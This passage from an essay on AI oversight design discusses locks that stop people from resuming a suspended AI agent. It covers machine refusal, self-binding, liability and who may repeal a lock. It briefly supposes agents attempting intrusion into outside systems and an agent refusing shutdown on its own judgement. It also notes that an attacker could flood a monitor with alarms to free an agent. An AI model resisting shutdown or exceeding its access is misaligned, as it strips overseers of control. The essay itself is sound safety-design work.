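*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) argues that a machine that always obeys isn't safe. It proposes that a machine should give its reasons for refusing an order, and that those reasons should determine whether the user can insist.

| Why the machine refuses | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
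| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine, or interfere with more important work | Only in an emergency |
| It would be illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |

The second and third rows differ because of consent. A surgeon or driver can accept a risk to themselves, but the workers standing near a robot haven't agreed to let its operator endanger them. Anyone who insists on overriding the lock must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the consequences.

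The scheme leaves some cases unresolved. For example, a blind person might tell a robot guide dog to cross a road while a car is running the red light. The danger is to the owner, so the table would let the owner insist, yet Slavkovik and colleagues say elsewhere that the owner should have no such choice. One way to reconcile the two is to count consent only when the person knows about the danger, and the owner can't see the car. Another problem is that many illegal acts also harm other people. Sending fraudulent emails is illegal, which would let the user insist, but it also endangers other people's money.

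The distinction still helps decide which suspensions to lock. If an agent has damaged only the company's own test files, the company can accept the risk of resuming it, and a warning may be enough. If the agent has been trying to enter other organisations' systems, those organisations would bear the loss. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's tests should continue after the first alarm. The engineer on duty shouldn't be able to accept that risk on an outsider's behalf by clicking a button.

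Sometimes outsiders are at risk either way. Resuming a hospital's ordering agent might expose patients' records, while leaving it off might delay their medicines. Consent doesn't settle such a case, so the designer has to go back to comparing the two losses.

It also matters whether the agent itself or a separate safeguard refuses an order. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a machine that judges orders itself. An agent that refused to shut down because it judged that stopping would endanger someone would break Microsoft's draft code, even if its reasons were good. A lock on resuming should therefore belong to a separate safeguard that the agent can't change, and the agent itself should only refuse to act.

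### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes deliberately limit their own future choices. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster based a theory of self-binding on this story. A person who expects to reason badly later can act rationally now by arranging the outside world so that the later decision has no effect.

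On this view, a lock that people choose beforehand is a form of human control. The company decides at a quiet moment that nobody should resume a suspended agent until someone has checked the logs, because a tired engineer at 3 a.m. may skip the check.

The United States has made a related argument about weapons. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine well enough to trust it. They quote an American delegation's point that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little judgement, while "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". American policy still kept some direct control by requiring a weapon that could not follow its operator's intentions to request more input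 or end the attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a difficulty with self-binding in his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983). A pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she demands it. When she does demand it, the doctor has to decide which request expresses what she really wants, the one she made calmly or the one she made knowing how much it hurts.

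An engineer facing a locked suspension is in the same position as the woman giving birth. The people who set the lock knew how often engineers make mistakes, but they didn't know what would happen that night. If the engineer learns something they could not have considered, such as a flood that has cut off a hospital's other suppliers, there is less reason to think the earlier decision is the better one. This is another reason to provide an emergency release.

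In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more cautious about applying self-binding to groups, citing the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. Something similar can happen in a company when managers set a lock that engineers must work under at night. To make the lock closer to self-binding, the managers could show the engineers the results of staged suspensions and ask whether they would choose the lock for themselves. If experienced engineers still object, they may know of useful interventions that the managers missed.

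A lock can also protect the person on duty from pressure. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) showed that people can gain in a conflict by giving up the power to yield. A bank robber has little reason to threaten a manager who can't open the safe before morning. Similarly, an engineer who can't resume an agent for 30 minutes can say so to a sales director who wants the work finished immediately.

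A lock counts as human control only if identifiable people chose it knowing which actions it would block, and people can change it later. If nobody remembers why the lock exists or has the authority to remove it, the people now responsible for the system do not control it, because it is still bound by a past decision.

### Who answers for harm during the lock

Suppose the monitor wrongly suspends an ordering agent, the engineer sees the mistake within a minute, and a customer suffers a loss before the lock opens. The lock prevented the engineer from stepping in, so it would be unfair to blame them, but people often blame whoever was closest to the controls.

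In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her main examples is Three Mile Island, where the control room gave operators misleading information.

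A similar case followed in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator could have braked and so was partly responsible, but Uber had chosen a design that depended on one person paying attention for hours with little to do.

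Giving people an override can make them answerable for failures they had little chance of preventing. Jalaeian and colleagues themselves note that people who are too busy to supervise the automation may still have to answer for actions "they cannot possibly control". A lock at least makes it clear that the operator had no control for a set period.

The responsibility then has to go to someone else. Slavkovik and colleagues would make a person who overrides a machine's refusal accept liability. By the same reasoning, a company that forbids people to override should accept liability for what happens while they can't. The company could assign responsibility in advance:

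| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A false suspension did harm before the lock opened | Whoever approved the lock and its fallback |
| The monitor raised far more false alarms than its supplier had stated | The supplier, and whoever accepted the figures without testing them |
| Nobody responded to the alert | Whoever arranged the staffing, unless someone ignored a clear duty |
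| An engineer entered false facts to open the lock | The engineer, and any manager who pressed them to do it |
| An engineer didn't use the emergency release | Whoever was responsible for training, if the engineer had never practised using it |

The law is already moving some responsibility to the companies behind automated systems. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving carelessness. Once the relevant parts of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, the person in the driver's seat will not be guilty of most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. The company that vouches for the car will answer to the regulator instead.

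Liability can also discourage people from using an override they formally have. If engineers must personally accept all the consequences before resuming an agent, few will resume it, even when the suspension is plainly wrong. The designer has then created a lock without admitting it, and nobody has measured the harm it does. The company should protect an engineer who follows the release procedure honestly, even if the decision turns out badly.

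### Who can change or repeal the lock

Locks preserve mistakes as well as good decisions. If the short-lived rule on reactor circulation pumps had been wired in, the wiring would have preserved a mistake. Software is easier to change than wiring, but that also makes a software lock easier to remove. A lock meant to hold for 30 minutes holds for only two if an engineer can delete it in that time.

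Repealing the lock should therefore take longer than a single incident lasts, and people who aren't handling the incident should decide on it. At the company with the 30-minute lock, someone who isn't waiting for the suspended agent's work might make that decision the next working day. The emergency release remains available, so nobody has to repeal the lock to deal with one bad suspension.

A next-day decision can be too slow if the monitor fails. In the earlier calculation, the lock stopped being worthwhile above 500 false alarms a day, and a faulty update might cause that many in an hour. If the lock switched itself off at that point, an attacker could set off hundreds of alarms to free a suspended agent. It is safer for a surge of alarms to summon the lock's owner, who can restore the monitor's previous version or bring in more people to check suspensions.

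The lock also gives power to whoever writes its rules. A manager might add "contacts a regulator" to the list of actions that suspend an agent, and call this protection against leaks. If the same manager had to approve every release, they could stop colleagues from using AI agents to report wrongdoing. The Germanwings co-pilot abused a lock that nobody outside the cockpit could open, and an office lock can have the same weakness, though with less severe results. The people who write the triggers shouldn't be the only ones who approve releases, and staff should be able to see the list of triggers and challenge it.

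Records make such abuse easier to find. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each version is installed. A company could keep the same records for its lock, including who changed a trigger, why, and who agreed. The regulation reserves its log for showing the authorities that a machine complies, but an AI company would do better to let its own reviewers read the log too, because they are more likely to notice a pattern before anyone complains.

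The company should also set a date for the lock to expire unless renewed, and bring that date forward whenever it replaces the model or the monitor. Renewal should require new figures so that it doesn't become a formality. The reviewers should include people who bear the losses on each side or represent those who do, such as a customer whose orders stop during a false suspension and a security specialist who can speak for the outsiders an agent might attack. Managers who bear neither loss may keep a harmful lock because removing it would look careless, or drop a useful one because it annoys their staff.
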